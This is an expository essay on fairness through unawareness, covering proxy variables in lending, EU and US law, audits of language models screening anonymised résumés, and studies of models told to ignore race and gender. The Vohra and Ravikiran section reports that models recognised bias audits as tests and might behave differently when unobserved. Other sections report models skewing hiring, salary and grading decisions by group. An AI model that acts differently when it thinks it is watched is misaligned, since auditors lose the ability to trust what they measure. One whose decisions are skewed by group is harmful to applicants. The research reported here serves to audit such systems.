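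These figures probably understate what lenders can infer now, because the Boston variables are mostly traditional ones, such as debts relative to income, and many lenders also buy data on shopping or phone use.

Gillis also found that the ordinary mortgage variables predicted whether an applicant was Black more accurately than the applicant's zip code did (AUC 0.86 versus 0.79), even though zip codes are the standard example of a proxy for race. Her text gives the higher figure to zip codes, but this contradicts her description of the curves, so she probably swapped the two. A lender that drops only zip codes may therefore keep the better proxy.

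Gillis tested the effect of deleting proxies by training an algorithm to predict loan defaults twice, first without race and then without race or the ten variables most closely correlated with it. The gap between the median predictions for white and minority borrowers was smaller the second time but didn't disappear. It shrank partly because the model had fewer variables to tell any borrowers apart.

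The evidence on recoverability is better than the evidence on pricing, because Gillis used real applications but simulated the defaults. She modelled which applications lenders had rejected and scaled the results to match public default statistics. If lenders had rejected minority applicants unfairly, the simulated defaults may overstate those applicants' risk. Her experiment shows that a gap can remain after the obvious proxies are deleted, but it can't establish how large the gap would be in a real loan portfolio.

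Deleting more variables also discards useful information. Gillis cites a 2019 report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in which one algorithmic lender's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, at average interest rates 16% lower. Some of the extra information may especially help minority borrowers. For example, traditional credit scores count mortgage payments but not rent, and minority borrowers are more likely to rent. Adding rental records may therefore make a lender's predictions fairer than deleting variables would.

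However, more data and more flexible models don't always help. Gillis also summarises work by Fuster and colleagues, who predicted that machine learning would slightly narrow racial differences in who gets a loan but widen those in interest rates. A lender could truthfully report progress on approvals while its minority customers paid more.

### Which inputs count as proxies

If deleting the protected attribute isn't enough, an obvious next step is to ban its proxies too. In 2019, the US housing department proposed a similar rule that would have let a lender defend an algorithm by showing that none of its inputs was a substitute or close proxy for a protected characteristic. The department dropped this defense from the final rule in 2020. Any such ban needs a definition of a proxy, and researchers disagree about what it should be.

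The broadest definition of a proxy covers every input that correlates with the attribute. Tschantz objects that it would cover almost everything. An auditor could go "proxy fishing" by trying different populations and measures of correlation until a chosen input counted as a proxy. The definition would also make the sickle-cell test a proxy for race, which seems odd when the test has far more to do with the disease. But it can also miss real problems if an auditor checks inputs one at a time and requires a minimum correlation. Each of the ten weak proxies in the earlier example has a correlation of only 0.2 with the group, so a minimum above 0.2 would miss all ten.

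*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) requires both association and use, and applies these criteria to the intermediate quantities that a model computes from its inputs. A quantity is a proxy if it and the protected attribute predict each other, and the model uses it if changing its value while holding the other inputs fixed can change the output. The paper also presents algorithms that find and remove components of a trained model that meet both criteria.

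Requiring that a proxy and the protected attribute each predict the other excludes some variables that reveal the attribute. Tschantz gives the example of a gym with separate changing rooms for men and women. The room a member uses is a proxy for sex under this definition. The member's locker number also reveals sex, but it isn't a proxy because sex doesn't reveal which of many lockers the member has. If a model worked out the room from the locker number, that intermediate result would count as a proxy.

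Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson adapted the approach to linear regression in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*. Looking at combinations of inputs makes a large difference. Each of the ten weak proxies alone has a correlation of only 0.2 with the group, but the number of them that a person has correlates with the group at about 0.54.

Kilbertus and colleagues also count effects that occur before the data reach the model, such as an applicant having a shorter work history because her name kept her from getting earlier jobs. If a model scores only that history, changing the name in the file won't affect the score, so Datta and colleagues would find no use of the name, but Kilbertus and colleagues would. The definitions would disagree in the opposite direction if a model subtracted points for the name but added the same number for the shorter history. The name's total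 effect would then be zero, but the model would still be using it.

The law professors Prince and Schwarcz (2020) call the use of an input proxy discrimination only if the input's value to the company comes at least partly from its association with the protected group. For an algorithm, this means that the input predicts the outcome at least partly because it reveals the attribute. The sickle-cell test doesn't meet this condition, but the proxy in the 10-point example does.

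An auditor can test for this by fitting the model with and without the attribute and comparing the weight on the suspected proxy. In the 10-point example, the proxy lowers an applicant's score by 6 points when the model excludes A and has no effect when the model includes it, so all of the proxy's weight came from substituting for A. If the weight had been the same in both models, the proxy would have been useful for some other reason.

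Tschantz points out that this test can mislead when inputs overlap. If two inputs are identical, a common method called ridge regression splits the weight equally between them. Adding either one to a model that already contains the other therefore lowers the other's weight, so each looks like a proxy for the other. Someone who knows the subject has to decide which one is the proxy.

The definition based on usefulness fits the derivation best, because it separates an input that carries a penalty from one that merely correlates with the group. But most inputs do some of both. A zip code may reveal race and also reflect local changes in house prices that affect defaults, and Gillis argues that nobody can usually separate the two. Tschantz concludes that a precise ban on proxy discrimination would have to either use an artificially narrow definition or rule out almost all classification. He thinks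 the phrase is still useful as a name for a group of related concerns.

That is a good reason to regulate the gap itself and to treat the proxies only as a possible explanation for it. Gillis argues for this kind of outcome testing, in which a regulator runs a lender's model on a set of borrowers and examines the resulting prices. Someone would still have to decide which price differences are justified.

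### Measuring the gap requires the attribute

The gap is the average score in one group minus the average score in the other, so computing it requires knowing who belongs to which group. The R-squared, the comparison of weights with and without A, and Pope and Sydnor's method also require this, so a company that never collects the attribute can't tell whether dropping it worked.

Dwork and colleagues note that an auditor can check a classifier for fairness using data that the classifier never receives. A lender could keep applicants' race in a separate file that the people who build and run the model can't open, and use it only to compare results. The Center for Financial Inclusion's *Reducing Bias in Algorithmic Decisions Cannot Rely on Blind Approaches* warns that leaving out sensitive data can make discrimination harder to detect and correct.

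When the attribute is missing, auditors often estimate it from names and addresses, which can make the measured gap too large or too small. In the blind model with one strong proxy, the true gap is 3.6 points. An auditor who sorts people by that same proxy measures a gap of 6 points, because the model lowers one set's scores by 8 points and the other's by 2. An auditor who uses a separate clue that is equally accurate but unrelated to the proxy within each group measures a gap of only 2.2 points. To correct either figure, the auditor would need to know how the clue relates to the model's inputs, and checking that usually requires the attribute for at least a sample of people.

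### The law in the European Union

European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation but not sex or age. A company that wants to test its model for ethnic bias therefore needs a legal basis for handling data on ethnic origin. The EU's AI Act originally provided one only for high-risk systems. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, which came into force in July 2026, extended this legal basis to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models.

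The European Commission had wanted to allow the processing whenever it was necessary for detecting or correcting bias. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the legislators restored the original Act's requirement that it be strictly necessary.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the conditions in the new Article 4a. A provider of a high-risk system must show that it couldn't correct the bias using other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data. It must limit re-use of the sensitive data, protect it with state-of-the-art security, and delete it once the bias is corrected. According to the law firm DLA Piper, a provider must meet all of these conditions.

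The rule lets companies use sensitive data briefly to measure bias, then requires them to destroy it. This protects people from misuse of the data, but it suits a single audit better than continuous monitoring. A bank that retrains its model every year may need to collect the data again each time, or argue that it can keep the data because its work on the bias isn't finished.

### The law on lending in the United States

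The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age, marital status and several other characteristics. For almost fifty years, Regulation B, which implements the Act, also recognised an "effects test" for what lawyers call disparate impact. Under this test, a lender could break the law through a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group and had no adequate justification, even if nobody intended the harm.

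In April 2026, the CFPB removed the effects test. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), argues that the Act lacks the wording about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on to recognise disparate impact under other statutes. Earlier regulators had relied on the Act's legislative history, including a 1976 Senate report saying that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices. The CFPB now considers that history insufficient. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the agency had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement.

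Under the new rule, neutral criteria that a lender adopts as proxies for a protected characteristic still count as intentional discrimination, according to the law firm blog Financial Services Perspectives (2026). But the algorithm in the 10-point example learned its proxy without anyone intending it to, so a lender with such a model would probably comply with the Act, however large the remaining gap. Fairness through unawareness is therefore now close to a complete defence under this statute, although it doesn't reliably remove the attribute's influence.

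The rule doesn't change liability for discriminatory effects under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, or under state laws. A lender that offers both mortgages and credit cards may therefore be judged on outcomes for its mortgages but only on intentions for its credit cards.

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued the CFPB in May 2026, arguing that the Act does permit claims of disparate impact. They didn't ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, so it took effect on July 21. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the two sides will file arguments until January 12, 2027, and says the loser will probably appeal.

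Lenders also differ in whether they have the data to measure a gap. Mortgage lenders must record applicants' race and sex, but Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask about them for other consumer credit. Congress passed a law in 2010 requiring lenders to collect data on small-business credit applications, including whether women or minorities own the business. The CFPB's latest rule implementing that law sets a compliance date of January 1, 2028.

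## Anonymised résumés read by language models

Employers increasingly use language models to score and shortlist job applications. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. One seemingly easy safeguard is to remove names from applications before a model reads them.

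A language model stays fixed while it evaluates résumés, but it has already learned from its training text which languages, clubs and hobbies are common in which groups. These details usually remain on a résumé after the name is removed.

To test whether details such as languages and volunteering matter, researchers write one résumé without a name and make copies that differ only in a few lines near the end, keeping education and work history the same. One copy might list Malay and volunteering at a mosque, and another Mandarin and a chess club. In separate requests, the researchers ask the model to guess the candidate's background, which measures how well it can recover that information, and to judge the candidate for a job, which measures whether it uses the information.

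Two such audits from 2026 both found that models can recover a candidate's ethnicity from a résumé without a name, but their findings differ on whether this affects the outcome.

### Singapore: 4,100 résumés and 18 models

For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) collected 100 job advertisements in Singapore, leaving out any that required a particular language. They had a model write one résumé for each job, with small weaknesses such as slightly too little experience, so that details added later could help the candidate as well as hurt. They then wrote sets of languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to add to the résumés, for men and women in four ethnic groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian). Each job had 41 résumés, five for each of the eight combinations of gender and ethnicity and one without any of these details.

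The models identified ethnicity with F1 scores of 0.925 to 0.997 and gender with 0.911 to 0.980. F1, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of a group's members that the model finds with how often it is right when it names that group. Tan and colleagues removed one kind of line at a time to see which ones revealed these traits. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model.

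| Lines left on the résumé | Ethnicity (F1) | Gender (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Languages, activities, volunteering, hobbies | 0.972 | 0.980 |
| Languages, activities, volunteering | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.861 |
| Languages, activities | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.774 |
| Languages | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.474 |
| None | 0.130 | 0.472 |

Languages were always removed last, so the fall from 0.972 to 0.130 shows that they are enough to reveal ethnicity, but not that the other lines reveal nothing. The final score is close to the baseline of 0.10, which a model would get by giving every résumé the same ethnicity. Gender behaves more like the weak proxies in the lending examples, since each kind of line makes the guess more accurate.

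People can do this too. When 32 professionals in Singapore saw all the lines, they scored 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.96 for gender.

### Outcomes in Singapore

For the first of two outcome measures, Tan and colleagues had a model compare each résumé with the same résumé without the extra section, showing the pair once in each order and allowing ties. A win counted as 1 and a tie as 0.5, so a model that ignored the section would give every group a win rate of 0.5. In occupations that employ similar numbers of men and women, the average win rates were 0.648 for Chinese versions, 0.608 for Caucasian, 0.593 for Malay and 0.580 for Indian.

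Every group did better than the bare résumé, so most of the advantage came from having the section at all. The differences between groups were smaller. Chinese men usually came first, and across all jobs the best and worst of the eight groups were 6.5 percentage points apart in the average model.

In the second setting, the models scored each résumé on its own from 1 to 100. Tan and colleagues then calculated each group's top-score rate, which is how often its résumés reached the highest score given to any version for the same job. If the extra lines made no difference, all 41 versions would tie and every group's rate would be 100%. The average rate was about 30%. The highest and lowest groups were 6.3 percentage points apart, and Malay women ranked lowest.

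When models were asked for a short explanation before the verdict, the average gap between groups rose to 7.2 points in both settings, and the average top-score rate fell to about 24%. But the gap grew for nine models and shrank for nine in the comparisons, and grew for ten and shrank for eight in the scoring, so there is no evidence of a general effect in either direction.

The added lines also differ in ways unrelated to ethnicity. Seven of the ten Chinese sets include a position such as captain, president or section leader, compared with three of the Caucasian sets, one of the Indian sets and none of the Malay ones. The models ranked the groups in nearly the same order. Tan and colleagues argue that job relevance is unlikely to be the only explanation, because the ranking was similar in male-dominated, female-dominated and balanced occupations. However, leadership experience could help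 a candidate in all three.

A follow-up test avoided this problem by having four models compare résumés that differed from the bare version only in a line listing languages. The Chinese version had the highest win rate in all four. The gap between the best and worst groups ranged from 0.8 points for a small Mistral model to 13.3 points for GPT-5 mini. The models might have favoured Mandarin because it is a useful skill in Singapore, where about three-quarters of residents are Chinese, or because it is a sign of ethnicity. Malay speakers are disadvantaged in both cases, but only the second would be proxy discrimination under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, and the test can't distinguish between them.

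### Sydney: the same language on every résumé

An employer could easily delete the languages line, so Chen and Xiao (2026) asked in *Beyond the Name* whether deleting it would be enough. They wrote 20 base résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and gave every version the same line, "English (Professional proficiency)". The versions differed only in a few sentences about community involvement, activities and interests, which pointed to an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. The cues came in three strengths, and each combination of background and strength had two texts. Including one unmarked version, there were 31 versions of each base résumé and 620 in all.

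Nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, read each résumé and either named a background or declined to answer. On average, they named the right one 75.7% of the time. With the strongest cues, every model was right every time. With the faintest, accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% across models. Random guessing among the five groups would be right 20% of the time, but a model that often declines to answer can score lower. Deleting the languages line is therefore not enough, and an audit that uses only obvious cues would miss these differences between models.

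The effect on decisions was tiny. When models scored each résumé's suitability out of 100, any effect shared by the minority groups was less than 0.13 points relative to the Anglo versions. Most models shortlisted everyone. For the rest, the differences between groups were well within the legal thresholds that Chen and Xiao considered.

A single effect estimated across all minority groups can be close to zero if a model favours some groups and penalises others. Chen and Xiao also warn that their measures may be too coarse to detect small effects. Still, although the models could infer ethnicity from most of these résumés, it made no detectable difference to their decisions.

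### When the model has to pick a winner

Chen and Xiao also ran 41,717 comparisons between pairs of résumés. When they forbade ties, the models overwhelmingly picked whichever candidate came first. The models also picked résumés with an extra section more often than those without one. Résumés whose extra section had no ethnic cues won 64.8% of the time, more often than any of the five versions with ethnic cues (58.8% to 63.4%).

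When the models had to choose between a minority version of a résumé and an Anglo one, the selection ratio was 0.39. If that means minority wins divided by Anglo wins, the minority versions won about 28% of the time. A common rule of thumb in US employment law treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, and 0.39 is far below that. The disparity disappeared when ties were allowed, and seven of the nine models then declared a tie in at least 94% of comparisons.

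Forced choices can exaggerate a difference because they record which candidate a model rates higher but not by how much. A model that would give one candidate 80.1 points and the other 80.0 may pick the first every time if it has to choose, leaving the second with a selection rate of zero.

If every pair appears equally often in both orders, a preference for the first position alone would make each candidate win half the time, so it can't explain the 0.39. The text must also have had some influence. Chen and Xiao call the ratio spurious, which is fair if someone takes it as a measure of how strongly the models favour Anglo candidates. It could still matter to an employer whose software makes a model rank applicants without ties, since a very slight preference would then decide between equally good candidates.

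The same thing happens outside hiring. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), a study of language models as judges, the model Gemma abstained in 937 of 1,000 cases when the instructions allowed it. When they didn't, it chose one side in 540 cases and the other in 460.

### What ties can hide

A tie isn't good evidence of fairness either. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five current models the same applicant profile under four names, one for each of four racial groups. The models tied the candidates every time, but they also did so every time the profiles differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. Anyone who reads four copies of the same résumé will probably rate them equally, whatever they think of the names.

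The models also seemed to recognise that they were being tested. When an open question asked what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. A model might behave differently when it doesn't recognise a test.

Vohra and Ravikiran therefore built a disguised version, in which the four candidates had profiles of different quality and each racial group appeared equally often at every quality level. The models could have tied these candidates but never did. In hiring, Black and White names differed by an average of only 0.008 places in a ranking of four, with a 95% interval of −0.044 to 0.060. Because the models ranked the candidates, this lack of a detectable difference is much stronger evidence than a row of ties.

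Frequent ties can also mean that a judge has stopped detecting real differences. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) found in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* that instructing a model to ignore presentation cues, such as citation formatting, can suppress its bias but also make it worse at telling good answers from bad ones. An auditor can check for this by including pairs in which one candidate really is better. Vohra and Ravikiran similarly planted known disparities in their medical triage rankings. Their method recovered the large ones well, but couldn't reliably distinguish the smallest ones from zero.

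Chen and Xiao's scores are better evidence than their ties, because a model that scores one résumé at a time cannot compare it with a near-identical copy.

### Why the two audits disagree

| | Tan and colleagues | Chen and Xiao |
|---|---|---|
| Base résumés | 100, slightly underqualified | 20, meeting every mandatory requirement |
| Languages listed | Different for each ethnic group | Identical |
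| Models | 18, including large commercial ones | 9 open-weight models |
| Recovery of ethnicity | F1 of 0.925 to 0.997 | 75.7% correct on average |
| Comparisons with ties allowed | Best and worst groups 6.5 points apart | At least 94% ties in seven models |
| Scores | Most group averages within 1% of the model's overall average | Shared minority effect under 0.13 points |

Some of the disagreement comes from the top-score rate, which can turn a tiny difference in scores into a large difference in outcomes. If one version of a résumé gets 72 and the other 40 get 71, only the first has the top score. Tan and colleagues also published average scores, which show that when the models gave no explanation, every group was within 2.3% of the model's overall average. Most were within 1%, or about 0.7 points on a typical score of 70. The underlying score differences were therefore small in Singapore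 too, though probably larger than in Sydney. Chen and Xiao also calculated top-score rates, but with only 20 base résumés the results were too imprecise to use, and the order of the groups changed from model to model.

A small difference in scores still matters when an employer interviews only the top few of several hundred applicants, but real applicants differ much more than these copies do. If their scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, adding one point to the score of one of two randomly chosen applicants would change which one scores higher only about 3% of the time.

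The treatment of ties explains Chen and Xiao's 0.39, but not why their results differ from the Singapore results, because Tan and colleagues also allowed ties. Both teams used a baseline résumé with no extra section, which can make a reward for more text look like a response to ethnicity. Comparing the groups with each other avoids that problem, and the Singapore groups still differed.

Weak cues aren't a full explanation either, since the strongest ones in Sydney revealed the candidate's background every time. The languages are a better explanation, because they were enough to change decisions in Singapore, and Chen and Xiao held them constant. The quality of the base résumés may also matter, because a club or a language is more likely to change the decision on a borderline candidate than on one most models would shortlist anyway.

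The difference could also come from the models. Both audits tested Qwen3-14B, so running it on both sets of résumés would show how much of the difference comes from the résumés.

The two audits show that a model's ability to infer a candidate's background doesn't predict how much that background affects its decisions. In Sydney, the models could usually identify a candidate's background but barely responded to it when scoring. In Singapore, all the models tested inferred ethnicity very well, yet the average gap between the best and worst groups ranged from 3.1 points for Llama 4 Maverick to 12 points for Gemma 3 12B. An employer who wants to know whether a model is fair therefore has to test its decisions rather than what it can infer about candidates.

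### Gender in the choice of words

A résumé can reveal gender even if it mentions no clubs or hobbies. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) studied German résumés written by language models. They took 30 anonymous profiles from a job-matching company, paired each with 40 names, and had several models write a résumé for every pair. They then deleted the names, replaced gendered job titles with neutral forms, and trained a simple classifier to guess the gender of the deleted name from the remaining words.

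The classifier was right 82.5% of the time for résumés by GPT-4o mini, 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 67.0% for Qwen3-8B, against 50% for guessing. The best clue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. GPT-4o mini used the gendered equivalents, *Fachmann* or *Fachfrau*, more often when the name was a man's. The researchers had merged those two words into one neutral form, which hid the gendered ending but not the model's choice of a gendered word over *Fachkraft*.

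The classifier could barely tell German names from Turkish ones, with an accuracy of 50% to 52% for the same three models. The profiles contained no ethnic information, so any trace of ethnicity had to come from how the models responded to the name.

This study measures only recoverability, and Leininger and colleagues caution that it isn't evidence of discrimination. It also concerns text written by models that had seen the name. Many applicants now use a chatbot to write their résumés, and some employers use one to summarise them. Employers who do so should remove the name first, because it may affect the wording of the summary.

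Wording can affect a model's decisions as well as reveal gender. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five older models to estimate a salary for each. The versions differed in the name, title and pronouns at the top, and in descriptions such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Every model's estimates were higher on average for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

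Keita and colleagues then varied each kind of cue in 300 résumés while holding the other constant. They used four of the models, each in the role of an ordinary recruiter and of a senior expert, which gave eight cases. A male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in four of the cases, by 1.2% to 2.0%, and the male descriptions raised it in all eight, by 1.0% to 2.9%.

Blacking out the top of the résumé would therefore leave much of the gap in place, though what remains may not all be bias. Some of the male versions said "technical lead" where the female version said "people manager", and a recruiter could reasonably expect those jobs to pay differently.

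### Which way the models lean

When résumés include names, recent models tend to favour the groups that human recruiters have often disfavoured. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on pairs of applications for about 6,000 real US job postings. The applications in each pair were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, approved applications with White names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with Black names. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points.

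The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes Rozado's evaluation of 22 models across 70 professions, which also found that nearly all the models favoured women.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make models behave well first overcorrected for the bias in the training text and later corrected it more accurately. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. That fits their explanation, but a single model from 2023 is weak evidence of how models used to behave.

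Vohra and Ravikiran's results also suggest that models now favour some groups over others only slightly. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups in hiring, lending and medical triage was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the models rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher than White ones on a five-point scale, and the interval only just excluded zero. In the rankings, being listed first seemed to matter at least as much as any group difference, although the two effects were too close in size to separate reliably.

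Gaps that are small in a simple test may be larger in real use. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which adding realistic details about the job led to gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates.

Which gender a model favours can also depend on what it has to decide. A preference for women in hiring can coexist with the higher salaries that Keita and colleagues' models estimated for men. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found both in the same experiment. For a given résumé, the model was more likely to hire a woman and rated her as more qualified, but recommended paying her less. An employer who tests only the shortlisting could miss the pay gap.

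In Singapore, where the résumés had no names, the models did the opposite and favoured Chinese and Caucasian men. This may be because developers have trained models to be careful around obvious signs of race or sex, such as names, but not around subtler ones. If so, removing the name could take away a cue that helps minority applicants and leave others that hurt them. Anonymity similarly hurt minority applicants at the French firms that had been favouring them. This explanation is speculative, because the audits with names mostly compared Black and White Americans, and none looked at Malay or Indian applicants in Singapore. Rerunning the Singapore résumés with names added would test it.

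### Deleting the free text

A rule can delete a name or a languages line, but it can't easily remove the signs of ethnicity from a paragraph about someone's life outside work. Chen and Xiao conclude that such paragraphs have to be cut entirely. In the Singapore audit, removing the whole section reduced recovery of ethnicity almost to the minimum, but those résumés were designed to contain no other clues. A real work history may mention a foreign university, a religious school or an employer in another country, and the German study shows that even the choice between two synonyms can be revealing.

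Cutting the section also removes information that an employer may need. A nurse who speaks Malay can talk to more patients, and running a sports club may be a school leaver's best evidence that they can organise people. Volunteering can show what someone did during a gap in paid work. The audits understate this loss, because Tan and colleagues excluded jobs that required a language, and both teams treated the added lines as irrelevant to the job.

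An employer that cuts the section has to cut it from every résumé. Both audits found that models favour a résumé with extra information over one without, so removing the section from only some résumés would put those candidates at a disadvantage.

A less drastic option is to replace the section with a form limited to what the job requires. If the job involves Malay-speaking customers, the employer could ask whether the applicant speaks Malay. It could also record "led a student club" without naming the club. This would keep some useful information and remove many of the clues, though a required language would still reveal a lot about ethnicity. Helsinki's staff did something similar by hand when they wrote summaries for hiring managers.

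## Telling a language model to ignore a fact, and hiding it from a copy

Research on hindsight bias shows that people are bad at disregarding what they know. This is because they can't redo their judgement without that knowledge. They can only guess how much it swayed them and adjust their answer by that amount, which may be too little or too much.

Anyone can check how a language model would answer without a fact by opening a new conversation with the same model and leaving the fact out. Christian and Mazor tested whether models could ignore a fact on request, and then whether they did better with access to a copy that had not been given it. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from 2024, and GPT-4.1, a commercial OpenAI model from 2025.

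### Asking a model to ignore race and gender

In each of their 65 yes-or-no scenarios, "yes" was the better outcome for the person. Christian and Mazor compared the eight versions that stated a gender and race with the blinded baseline, and measured each answer in log-odds:

response = ln[P(yes) / P(no)].

A response of 0 means the model is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no", and each additional unit multiplies the odds of a "yes" by about 2.7. The table shows how far the answers were from the blinded baseline on average, in either direction.

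| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Judge only a redacted version in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Without any instruction, the average shift for Qwen would turn an evenly balanced answer into one that was 79% certain, and the average shift for GPT-4.1 would make it 98% certain. Many of the shifts probably didn't change the verdict, though, because a model that moves from 6 to 10 on this scale answers "yes" both times.

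Every instruction moved the answers further from the baseline, and asking the models to answer as if they didn't know moved them furthest. This distance doesn't measure discrimination, because an instruction that added 5 to everybody's score would move the answers far from the baseline but keep the groups equal. The instructions had a similar effect, making the models say "yes" more often in general. They also reduced some of the differences between groups, though both models still favoured Black people under all three of the simple instructions, and Qwen's preference for women grew slightly under two of them.

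The last row of the table shows the same mixed result. Christian and Mazor asked the model to rewrite the case without race or gender, supplied a correct rewrite as if the model had written it, and told the model to judge only that text. Differences between groups were then no longer statistically significant, so the method worked fairly well as a safeguard against discrimination, but it failed to reproduce the blinded decision.

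Some of the distance may come from the wording of the instructions. The blinded prompts appear to have contained no such instruction, and asking a model what it "would have" decided may change its answer even when there is nothing to ignore. Adding the same sentence to the blinded prompts would show how much of the 5.46 and 9.24 is due to wording.

Wording alone can't explain the cases in which a preference reversed. In a scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 favoured male applicants of all four races, by 0.67 on average. When asked to answer as if it didn't know, it favoured female applicants by 1.95. When told not to discriminate, Qwen went from a slight preference for women to a larger one for men. These reversals look like what happens when a person tries to correct for a bias without knowing its size.

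### Other facts and newer models

No one appears to have repeated this experiment on models from 2026, but several related studies used newer models than Christian and Mazor did.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, asked nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to forecast events from 2023 to 2025 and told them to use only what was known before January 2023. If the instruction had worked, the models would have forecast events covered by their training data no better than later ones. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in performance between the two. The remaining gap was larger for models trained to reason at length, even though their written reasoning almost never mentioned a fact from January 2023 or later.

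Later questions could have been harder, so Li and colleagues compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell after the end of GPT-5.1's training data but mostly within DeepSeek-V3.2's. They scored forecasts by squared error, where 0 is perfect and always guessing 50% scores 0.25. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although they did about equally well on events that neither could have known about. Using a fresh copy of a model would not help here, because the copy has the same knowledge from the same training.

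Newer models may overcorrect instead. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked models how likely an outcome was in an everyday situation. In another condition, Jhang told them that the outcome had happened and asked them to set this aside. Hindsight bias would raise the second estimate, because outcomes seem likelier once they have happened. But GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave lower second estimates, by at least 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points depending on the model and its settings. The instruction had some effect, because Sonnet's estimates were 3.9 points higher without it. The situations don't involve race or gender, and they come from a public dataset, so the models may have seen them in training. Still, an error of a few points is much less alarming than Christian and Mazor's figures, and it would be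 a mistake to assume that current models fail as badly as Qwen2.5-7B.

Models that grade other models' work have trouble ignoring earlier grades. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites an experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues in which judges shifted their scores towards a previous score they had been shown, and telling them to disregard it didn't remove the effect. For this reason *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026), which audits a system for spotting illicit cryptocurrency payments, has the judge answer before it sees the score, rather than relying on a change to the prompt.

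### Consulting a blinded copy

Christian and Mazor's remedy is a tool that lets the model send a prompt to a fresh copy of itself and read the reply. The copy receives only that prompt, so if the model leaves out the person's race and gender, the copy can't get them from the earlier conversation.

The models rarely called the copy on their own. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen called it 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 24%. When told to answer as if they didn't know race and gender, Qwen called it 8% of the time and GPT-4.1 35%. When told not to discriminate, they almost never called it.

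The prompts the models wrote for the copy could also reveal the person's gender. GPT-4.1 never stated race or gender, but it left in a gendered pronoun in 33% of its calls under the "ignore" instruction and 18% under the other. Qwen did so in 78% and 65%, and sometimes stated the gender outright. Some prompts also omitted the question. GPT-4.1 therefore obtained a properly blinded opinion in at most about 29% of cases (82% of the 35% in which it called the copy), and Qwen in at most about 7%.

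To find out what models do with a *good* blinded opinion, Christian and Mazor wrote the redacted prompts themselves. They showed the model the full case, a correct call to the copy, and a reply of "yes" or "no", then measured the final answer. If c is the copy's probability of saying "yes", the chance that the model says "yes" is

P(yes) = c · P(yes | copy says yes) + (1 − c) · P(yes | copy says no).

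If a model always follows the copy, its P(yes) equals c, which is the blinded decision. Both models followed the copy most of the time. Their answers were closer to the baseline than with no instruction, and no group had a significant advantage.

### Whether the bias falls to zero

Christian and Mazor write that with a blinded copy the effects of the redacted attributes "go to zero by construction." This is true of the copy's answer, but the final answer comes from a model that has read the full case. The two conditional probabilities in the equation can still depend on race, and if they do, the bias returns. An employer could avoid this by using the copy's answer directly. Christian and Mazor mention a version of this, in which the model redacts the conversation and continues as the blinded copy. The employer would then have no record of when the full model's answer differed from the blinded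 copy's, and Christian and Mazor consider that record an advantage of their method.

The guarantee also covers only what the redaction removes. In the experiment, all eight versions of a case were identical without race and gender, so the copy couldn't have treated them differently. Real applications from men and women still differ after redaction, and models can often infer a candidate's background from the rest of a résumé. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) proposes another way to stop irrelevant personal details from making a model's answers worse, but it also deals only with details that the user states and leaves those that a model infers to future research.

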